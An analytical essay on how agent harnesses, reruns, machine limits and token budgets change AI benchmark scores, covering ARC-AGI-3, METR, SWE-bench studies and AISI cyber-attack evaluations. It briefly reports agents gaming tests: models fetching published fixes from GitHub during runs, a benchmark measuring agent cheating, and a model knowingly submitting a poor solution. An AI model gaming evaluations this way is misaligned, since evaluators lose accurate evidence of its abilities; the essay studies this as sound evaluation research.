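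The harness probably stayed the same in its main respects. In the spring, its instructions said that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI found that the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not its private reasoning. In September, ARC Prize described a harness in which the model decides what to preserve in visible notes. These three accounts appear to describe the same mechanism. Neither ARC Prize's post on Astra nor its testing policy announced a change, and ARC Prize left GPT-5.6's score of 7.78% on its results page.

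It is less clear whether the September harness still truncated long histories. ARC Prize wrote in September that notes last throughout a game, and did not mention the 175,000-character limit. If the limit still applied, old notes would have disappeared along with the oldest messages unless the model copied them into each new reply. Astra may have done that, or ARC Prize may have changed how the harness handles long histories. Rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol in the September harness would settle the question, but ARC Prize has not reported such a run. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is probably due to the model, though some of it could come from an unannounced change in the harness.

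### A separate test with code tools

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, built by one of the benchmark's early outside testers. PRO-LONG gives the model a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can write and run programs. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

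This test is easy to confuse with the Provider Adapter, which supplies memory but no code tools. Astra scored 99.9% without PRO-LONG. ARC Prize gives no overall PRO-LONG score in its post and treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Withheld memory or extra help

OpenAI says the Standard harness withheld memory that the model had learned to use. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's account. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI by the same procedure as far as possible. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move and had to continue from a record of moves and a few notes would be taking a different and much harder test.

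ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness anyway. The harness provides all the information, and the model only has to decide what to write down. Astra's results show that this is a skill models can improve. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the time, the player's position and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than other models' notes. An agent needs the same skill when it has to hand a long job to a fresh copy of itself.

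Another advantage of visible notes is that people can read them. The adapter preserves what ARC Prize calls "opaque reasoning state", which ARC Prize cannot inspect. Evaluators have less evidence of why a model succeeded when only the developer can read the important information carried from move to move.

But the adapter's features don't seem to be the kind of help ARC Prize set out to exclude. The *ARC-AGI-3* report objects to "task-specific external handholding", and neither retained reasoning nor compaction contains any information about puzzle games. The report also lets models use their own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize can't see them. And it predicts that the best general ideas will move from outsiders' harnesses into developers' harnesses and then into the models. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting. Users asked models to reason in writing, and OpenAI later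 built this into its o1 model. Retained reasoning looks like another such idea.

OpenAI therefore has the stronger argument about what GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra can do. That matters most for a test before release, because customers can switch on both settings from the first day. ARC Prize's stronger argument is about comparability, but the same software does not suit all models equally well. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had reached GPT-5.6 Sol through an older kind of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July was partly due to the difference between the APIs.

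### Chollet's line and the decision to publish both scores

In response to OpenAI's July results, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepted general API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user can turn on. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

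Retained reasoning and compaction fall on the permitted side of this line. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that falls on the other side. Frieder entered it in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which allows purpose-built systems. The system runs an open model, compressed to fit on one graphics card, inside the Codex harness. The agent tests its theories with short sequences of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. Frieder also trained a version of the model by reinforcement learning and switched to it six hours into the nine-hour run. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than Astra scored in the Standard harness, although the games may have been different. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the score reveals little about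 the underlying model.

Chollet's line covers software but not training. A developer can train a model on thousands of imitation puzzles and then take the test in a standard harness. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used those benchmarks' colour coding in its reasoning, though the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the coding. Because a shared harness can't prevent this, ARC Prize relies on keeping its test games private and making them unlike the public ones.

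In September ARC Prize decided to report results from both harnesses and label each one. It now uses one harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the context features its developer built for it. This is sensible, but the scores need to keep their labels wherever they appear. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column, which appears to mix the two harnesses.

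Results from December 2026 show why both numbers are worth having. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page gives Fable 5.2 a score of 97.7%, which must come from the adapter, since it is higher than the best Standard score. So GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one harness and Fable 5.2 in the other. In the notation from the start of this section, with GPT-6.2 Astra as A and Fable 5.2 as B, the figures are

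100 − 97.7 = (70.3 − 81.2) + (29.7 − 16.5),

or 2.3 = −10.9 + 13.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's small lead with the adapters exists only because it gains more from its adapter than Fable 5.2 does. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gains more still, going from 49.8% to 97.5%.

A ranking in the Standard harness thus partly measures how well each model manages without its usual memory, and a different standard harness might have produced a different order. But the adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly separate the models, and a lead of 2.3 points between single runs could easily be chance. The Standard harness still separates these three models by more than 30 points. Its scores also rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, when the adapter score had almost no room to rise.

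## The case that a competent simple harness is enough

Evaluators who hold the third view accept that a bad harness can ruin a test, but they think planners, reviewers and teams of agents add little to a competent one. A capable model can make its own plan, notice a failed command and check its own work. If this is right, an evaluator can test every model in one small harness and miss very little.

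The earlier calculation about compounding errors shows what this view assumes. For a model that got 5% of its steps wrong on a 30-step task, a harness that repaired four errors in five added 53 points to the chance of finishing. Suppose a newer model catches most of its own mistakes, so that only 0.2% of its steps go wrong. The same harness then raises the chance from

0.998^30 ≈ 0.94 to 0.9996^30 ≈ 0.99.

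The gain from the harness has fallen from 53 percentage points to about 5. On a 500-step task, though, the harness would still raise the chance of success from 37% to 82%. Better models should therefore make elaborate harnesses unnecessary on tasks they can nearly do already, but perhaps not on much longer ones.

A simple harness also leaves more of the work to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark whose harness handled retries, duplicates and submission itself. Two frontier models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those decisions back to the model and graded its records against the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. The old grader had also given invented records full marks, so the harness was only part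 of the problem.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its time-horizon tests in two harnesses of its own, and some critics doubt that these are good enough. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to Claude Code and Codex, and argues that METR's chart misses that progress. In February 2026 METR reported a direct test of this criticism.

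One of METR's two harnesses is the plain ReAct loop. Codex is a similar loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan the next steps. Triframe, METR's other harness, does the most before each action: one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the harness carries out only the top-rated one. Claude Code and Codex come with much longer instructions, and each company has tuned its harness for its own models.

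METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Its researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Both comparisons were between a general-purpose harness and a developer's product. They were not strictly between a simple harness and an elaborate one, because Triframe is more elaborate than Codex.

The researcher compared time horizons using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and recalculates both horizons each time. Opus 4.5's horizon was longer in Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, or about half. GPT-5's horizon was longer in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe, but not significantly.

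These percentages show which harness came out ahead, not by how much. METR's horizons have wide margins of error, as METR concedes in a reply to the critical essay, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. The researcher claims only that the two products don't make "a huge difference".

Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, so the researcher repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The check did not cover Codex.

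The researcher gives several other reasons for caution. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though the researcher doubts this would more than double the time horizon. METR's adaptations of the two products were "still rough around the edges", and extra instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. METR's tasks also differ somewhat from real work.

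People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to save its changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of a four-step plan, realised that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the answers. The result therefore doesn't show what a skilled person could do working with the model in either product, which may be how a real attacker would use it.

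METR had found no major gains in earlier trials either, with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. But its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. So METR compared each product with the better of its two harnesses, and an evaluator with only one of them might have found a larger gap.

### Comparing a change of harness with a plain rerun

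An agent's score usually varies from run to run, even with the same setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore tested whether switching harnesses changes the results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The first two have special file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction. Mini-SWE-agent is a simple command-line loop that does not manage the context.

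Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. They kept the 45 hardest tasks as one set and tested four of the models on a larger set of 447 others. All the reported runs were offline, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

On the hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

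This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Let p and q be a model's chances of solving a task in two harnesses. Runs in different harnesses disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while two runs in the same harness disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

(p − q)².

A harness that added 10 percentage points to the chance of success on every task would therefore change only one more outcome in every 100 than a rerun would. The 13% figures suggest that few tasks depend heavily on the harness, but they don't rule out a modest gain on every task.

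Liu and Han's pass rates on the larger set are more informative. In eight of the twelve comparisons of two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code's pass rate was 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as many tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step.

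The newest frontier model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it scored 95.1% in Claude Code and about 93% in the other two, which leaves little room for any harness to help. Liu and Han also tested the earlier Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and in a version a year older. Each time, it stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set.

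There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when its reply hits the length limit. The limit ended 34 attempts, and all but one failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

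The harness often had more effect on cost than on the number of tasks solved. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 hard attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance, but each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code. Other studies of coding agents found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

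### Whether better models need less help

If models are taking over the harness's work, the gain from an elaborate harness should shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in both the simple mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repairs, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest.

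That decline amounts to about ten tasks. If the two harnesses disagreed on 15% of tasks, each lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between the leads would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. So the measured decline of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so there was no steady decline.

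The pattern reversed on longer and more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which it can run and observe. Only the newest models reliably did better in OpenCode on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues found a similar turning point on GitTaskBench, where the agent has to work out how to use an existing code repository for a practical task.

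On the full set of 200 ProgramBench tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1, 52.5 and 52.8 in the same three harnesses. Both models scored 7 to 9 points higher in OpenCode and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and that consistency makes the gains hard to dismiss.

The researchers then added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent. File tools raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.5. Subagents that studied the original program, compared the copy with it and reviewed the result raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose subagents lowered the scores, and compressing the context lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points. With all the components together, both models came within about 2 points of their scores in Claude Code. Most of the gain came from a fairly small harness, which fits the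 third view, but part of it came from subagents designed for this kind of task.

For example, the fuller harness helped Qwen3.7-Max copy a program called jq. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran the original 133 times, mostly on small details, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller harness, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. With another program, the model ran the original too few times in mini-SWE-agent, only 3 before writing its copy, and the fuller harness raised that to 45.

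Before running the experiments in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that frontier models would depend less on the harness. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require web searches or reading files. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two harnesses that separate planning from action. Excluding runs damaged by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28.

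The 28 points measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two harnesses shared one set of tools, and Opus 4.7 improved by about the same amount in both, so the tools may account for much of its gain. Tools cannot explain every difference between harnesses, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions in one of the two that shared tools and 75.2% in the other.

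The gap between harnesses can also shrink on a fixed benchmark because scores approach 100%. A harness that multiplies the odds of success by 1.65 raises a 50% score by 12 points but a 90% score by less than 4. This may explain the small gap on the easier GAIA questions, but not the lack of one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored only 34% in both harnesses. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models on repair tasks of this kind, in which case the harness would help less.

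Both studies switched off the models' reasoning, which probably exaggerates the value of a harness that plans for the model. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. The 11-point drop amounts to only about five tasks, but it fits the idea that reasoning and an elaborate harness partly substitute for each other. The gains on ProgramBench and GAIA may therefore be smaller for frontier models as people normally use them, with reasoning on.

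### Tracing the large gaps to their sources

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. Its first example is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

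Zhang, Xu and colleagues took both figures from Morph, a company that makes a search subagent for coding harnesses, and do not give the budget for either run. The lower figure comes from Scale AI, which runs all models in the same harness. Scale Labs says it used SWE-Agent for the benchmark's original results. The higher figure is self-reported, according to Quesma (2026).

Other listings make the gap look smaller. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists Opus 4.5 at 51.6% in SWE-Agent and 50.2% in mini-SWE-agent, and AI Stats gives 52% as an average of five attempts. If this SWE-Agent figure and the earlier one are both right, the same model's scores differ by nearly 6 points in nominally the same harness, and Claude Code leads the higher score by only about 4. Aggregators like these are not reliable enough to support a new estimate, but they are a good reason not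 to treat 9.5 points as an established effect of the harness.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, reports the largest differences in score between harnesses. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, harnesses built for the task beat a generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, they did better in 9 of 12. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite gaps on SWE-bench Verified of 34 points for GPT-5 (46% against 12%), 34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini.

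Rerun noise could not plausibly produce gaps that large. But the better harness was SWE-Agent, a fairly ordinary loop with tools for editing code. The generalist harness was also cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the amount of computing differed too. These results show how badly a model can do in a harness that doesn't suit the task, but they aren't evidence that it needs anything more elaborate than SWE-Agent.

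CORE-Bench is a harder case for the third view. Daniel Vaughan's *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts Opus at 42% in a minimal harness and 78% in Claude Code. The leaderboard's developers had tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a harness they had built for the benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms that the model did drastically better in Claude Code, "especially after fixing a few grading errors". A precise comparison would need the same corrected grading for both harnesses. Even so, CORE-Agent seems to have held back Opus 4.5, although it had been the better choice for older models.

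Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs in each of three harnesses. The fullest harness beat the most basic one by 8.5 points for two of the models and 13 for the third. The variance between harnesses averaged 18.5 squared points, compared with 2.4 between models, a ratio of 7.8.

The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen models with similar scores. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the scores of three equally good models would vary by about 2.2 squared points through chance alone. At the 7% typical of their easier tasks, the figure would be about 1.2. The models may hardly have differed, in which case almost any real effect of the harness would produce a large ratio. Chance would also explain many of the six ranking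 changes the researchers report.

The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are well above this noise, but the step limit may have enlarged them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 140 steps in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so the limit may have cut off many runs in the basic harness that would have succeeded with more steps.

The researchers say that an experiment on long tasks with comparable models would count against their thesis if the model mattered more than the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to this, covering three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. One harness was mini-SWE-agent, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files.

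### Adapters, reruns and machines

A difference in score between two harnesses may come from their adapters rather than the harnesses themselves. An adapter is the code that passes a task to the harness and returns the answer in the form the grader expects. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the 27-point range the study found across five harnesses.

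Smaller faults of this kind are common. METR had to rescore some runs because its grader rejected correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave the agent a different version of a program than the grader used, which spoiled 13 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues found that in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

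Variation between reruns is the second source of false gaps. Scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can vary by as much as 6 points, according to a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference on a standard test. Over both runs, no difference was significant. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

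Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that varied only these resources. The same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than under strict limits.

Two things caused this. Under strict limits, the system shut down an agent's container (its isolated workspace) after even a brief spike in memory use. Raising the limits to three times the benchmark's specification cut these and similar faults from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but scores hardly rose, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which used up the available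 memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less.

On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched, and that advice should apply to harnesses too. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and 78.2% in the Terminus 2 harness, and he attributes the whole 5.2-point gap to the harness. Unless we know that both runs had the same machine limits, we can't tell how much of the gap the harness caused.

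### Harnesses that help one model and hurt another

Averages over several models can hide large effects. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 98 scientific tasks, such as cleaning laboratory data and deciding what conclusions it supports. The paper tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Gain from using Claude Code |
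|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | 14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | 6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |

The effect of the harness depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. An evaluator who used only Claude Code would place GLM-5.3-Flash 25 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash, while one who used only Codex would place it 5 points behind. The two harnesses look equally good overall because the four differences average −0.1.

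*SciWorkBench* gives one average score per pairing, without reruns. Chance is still unlikely to explain the largest differences, because GLM-5.3-Flash did better in Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex on three separate sets of tasks (biology, chemistry and materials science, and physics). A poor connection between model and harness is harder to rule out. None of the four models comes from the maker of either harness, and Claude Code typically reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer. Gemini's 22 points in Claude Code could partly reflect a fault in that layer.

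Training may explain some interactions. A model trained with one harness's tools can come to depend on them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Other interactions have simpler causes. For example, OpenCode fails to continue a long reply, which hurts only models that write long replies.

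If two models' results move in opposite directions when the harness changes, that alone doesn't show that the harness's effect depends on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, first in each developer's harness and then in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 cheated more in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated less, by between 4 and 5 points each after weighting, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Larger studies do find that the best harness changes with the model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses on six benchmarks, in more than 52,000 attempts. OpenCode came first overall, but the harnesses' ranking changed between models and between benchmarks.

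### Which gaps survive

The table compares the main experiments that held the model fixed and changed the harness.

| Study | Design | Models | Gap between harnesses | Check on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | General harness against developer's product, equal token budgets | 2 | No significant difference in time horizon | Bootstrap |
| Liu and Han | 3 harnesses, 45 hard and 447 other repairs | 7 | Mostly within 5 points, with exceptions of 8 to 14 | Reruns |
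| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 harnesses, 642 repairs | 3 | 0.3% of variation | Large task set |
| Vats and Golev | 3 harnesses, 50 command-line tasks | 2 | 0 to 8 points | Bootstrap |
| Hu and colleagues | mini-SWE-agent against products, 200 whole programs | 2 | 7 to 9 points | Same direction in all four comparisons |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 harnesses, 100 repairs, 50 steps | 3 | 8.5 to 13 points | Two runs |
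| Starace | 3 harnesses, 139 assistant questions, unequal tools | 5 | Up to 28 points | Three attempts, bootstrap |
| *SciWorkBench* | 2 harnesses, 98 science tasks | 4 | 6 to 15 points, in both directions | Same direction across fields for three models |

The third view holds up well for repairing existing software. Several capable models did about as well with a bare command line as in Claude Code, given enough steps and a working connection to the test. On such tasks, a lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that one harness is better.

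Larger gaps remain when a harness lacks something the task requires, such as suitable tools or, on ARC-AGI-3, the model's memory of its own reasoning. A harness therefore has to be competent for the specific task, and an evaluator may not know in advance what that task needs. Larger gaps also remain with particular pairings of model and harness, where a score can drop by 8 to 15 points for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. A harness that worked well for many earlier models may therefore still work badly for a new one.

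The third is long, open-ended work. The gains on ProgramBench are the best evidence, although Hu and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 steps to 300, and OpenCode and Claude Code can fit several actions into one step. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in hacking, where ARTEMIS hardly helped GPT-5 on short challenges but seemed to help it on a live network. None of the eight experiments in the table tests a model's ability to attack networks, and most of their tasks are much shorter than the attacks that worry evaluators. The evidence that a simple harness is enough is therefore strongest for ordinary coding, where missing an ability matters least for safety.

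## How much of the gap comes from the computing budget

Differences in the amount of computing may explain some gaps that look like effects of the harness. GPT-5 worked for 16 hours in ARTEMIS but stopped within 20 minutes in Codex, and Irregular allowed GPT-5.2-Codex 20 times as many turns as it had allowed GPT-5. If the extra computing produced most of the gains, evaluators should keep a simple harness and pay for longer runs. But longer runs in a poor harness will mostly add cost if the gains came from the software. The three views disagree about whether to prioritize better software or longer runs, because few evaluators have the staff and money to do both thoroughly.

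### Why a long run needs memory

A harness limits how much of its budget a model can put to use. Most harnesses resend the whole history with every call, so a budget that counts everything the model reads runs down faster as the conversation grows. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the context window holds 200,000. The window is full after 100 steps, by which time the model has processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 10 million tokens.

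If the harness can't shorten the history when it fills the context window, the run ends, and raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens changes nothing. If the harness drops the oldest messages, the run continues, but the model may use the extra tokens to work out again what it had already learned, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3.

Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent ended on 11 of the 45 hard tasks because the model overflowed its context window. This happened at most once in Claude Code and OpenCode, which use compaction. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in these two harnesses, so compaction would have turned few of the failures into passes.

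A harness's own text can also use up much of the budget. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 104 steps per hard task in Claude Code, so this text came to about 1.7 million tokens per task. Under a cap of 2.5 million, less than a third would remain for the work. A cap in dollars would put Claude Code at less of a disadvantage, because developers charge much less for text that the model has just read.

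Some of the waste comes from a software fault. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares one model, Kimi K3, in five harnesses. Several of them started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the model used tokens on failed imports and retries. A larger budget might have hidden this fault, but fixing it would have cost less. Another kind of waste occurred at nearly the same rate in all five harnesses, so it probably came from the model and the tasks.

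### Fifty million tokens or a thousand turns

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published a test of much longer runs, each using part of its private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns and used a similar method.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Earlier models often levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Larger budgets still improved their results, but models released in November 2025 improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

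AISI acknowledges that it cannot say precisely how much the harness and the model each contributed. Old and new models ran in the same type of harness, so the harness alone does not explain why the new ones gained more. But the new models may have been better at working from a compacted history. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to do this. If so, the new models might have gained little in a harness without compaction, and AISI reports no matching runs in such a harness.

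A result from two months later comes closer to isolating the effect of the budget. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the model also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. This is only one task, but a test under the cap would have suggested that it was too hard for the model.

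Budget also matters because almost anyone can increase it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. This required no particular technical skill from the operator, whereas building something like ARTEMIS does. Evaluators worried about unskilled attackers with some money therefore have good reason to test long runs first.

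### The capability curve

To draw a capability curve, an evaluator records how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding. The curve shows the share of all attempts that had succeeded by each token count, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of tokens takes up the same width. METR (2026) observes in a review of ways to measure ability that a single score at a reasonable budget is enough if the curve flattens early. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes, so the score is only a lower bound.

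AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, which is

log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings, or 25 / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

AISI's real success rates also rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling. The hypothetical line would cross a threshold set at 20% success at about 14 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report that the model was far below the threshold. The same line reaches 50% at about 660 million tokens, but extrapolating that far is unreliable because a success rate can't keep rising in a straight line and may level off well before 100%.

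Evaluators need a rule for deciding when a curve has flattened. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its slope at the largest budget they tested was less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this rule, none of the ten models they assessed on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

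If a model's score stops rising as its computing budget grows, that shows a limit only for the harness tested. A model that keeps forgetting its earlier work will stop improving at some budget, and its curve will look just like that of a model that has reached the limit of its abilities.

The straight line plausibly comes from averaging across tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. Each task's curve therefore climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets. That range differs from task to task, so the average of the curves slopes gently.

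For the same reason, many short attempts may not replace a long one. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each will probably all fail. If each short attempt instead had an independent 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt.

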